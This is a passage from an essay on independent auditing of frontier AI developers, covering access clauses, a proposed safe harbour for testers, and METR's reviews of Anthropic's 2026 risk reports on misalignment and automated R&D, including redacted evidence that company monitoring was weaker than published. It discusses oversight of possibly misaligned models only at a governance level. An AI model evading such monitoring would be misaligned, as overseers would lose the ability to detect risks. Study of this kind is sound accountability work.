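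The five broader clauses may not apply to an auditor that builds no models of its own, but an auditor that is unsure whether they apply may decide not to risk losing access. Abraham and Bucknall cite one case in which a provider cut off access. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent auditor.

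An auditor can avoid the problem by negotiating a contract with the provider, but the provider can then recognise the auditor's account and may be able to end the contract after a bad result. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for auditing, governance or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set time. If testers could give notice after the test, the provider would not know in advance which account to treat well.

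### When the public cannot see the evidence

An auditor with deep access may be able to tell that a conclusion no longer holds, but readers often cannot check the auditor's reasons. They then have to take a lot on trust, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an internal version and a redacted public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July, as the report claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

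If the risk is low because a model lacks certain abilities, a more capable model removes the main support for that conclusion, even if Anthropic leaves every prompt and filter unchanged. A reader would need to know this before applying the July conclusion to a model released in November.

Some of the evidence appears only in the internal version. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's public report alone would therefore have given readers too favourable a picture. Those who also read the review would know this, but they could not judge how serious the examples were and would have to trust METR's interpretation.

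METR in turn had to trust Anthropic, because it based its review entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments, and none affected the conclusions. If METR had not disclosed all this, readers could not have distinguished a complete review from one with its worst findings removed.

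METR had broader access for its next review, published in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. So the two organisations could disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed even when METR had seen much of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds, and the August report describes updates to those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

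Anthropic heavily redacted METR's related study of how fast the company's research was accelerating. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the withheld material it covers.

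Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. An auditor in that position could still soften its findings to keep its access. There is some evidence against this in METR's case. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR's review of the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, and Anthropic gave METR more access later in the year.

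Readers would have to take less on trust if a second party could see the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full audit report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. They also propose a body that sets standards for AI auditors, inspects their work and can withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the US board that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Enron accounting scandal. Such a body could examine the withheld examples and report whether they supported METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, without publishing them.
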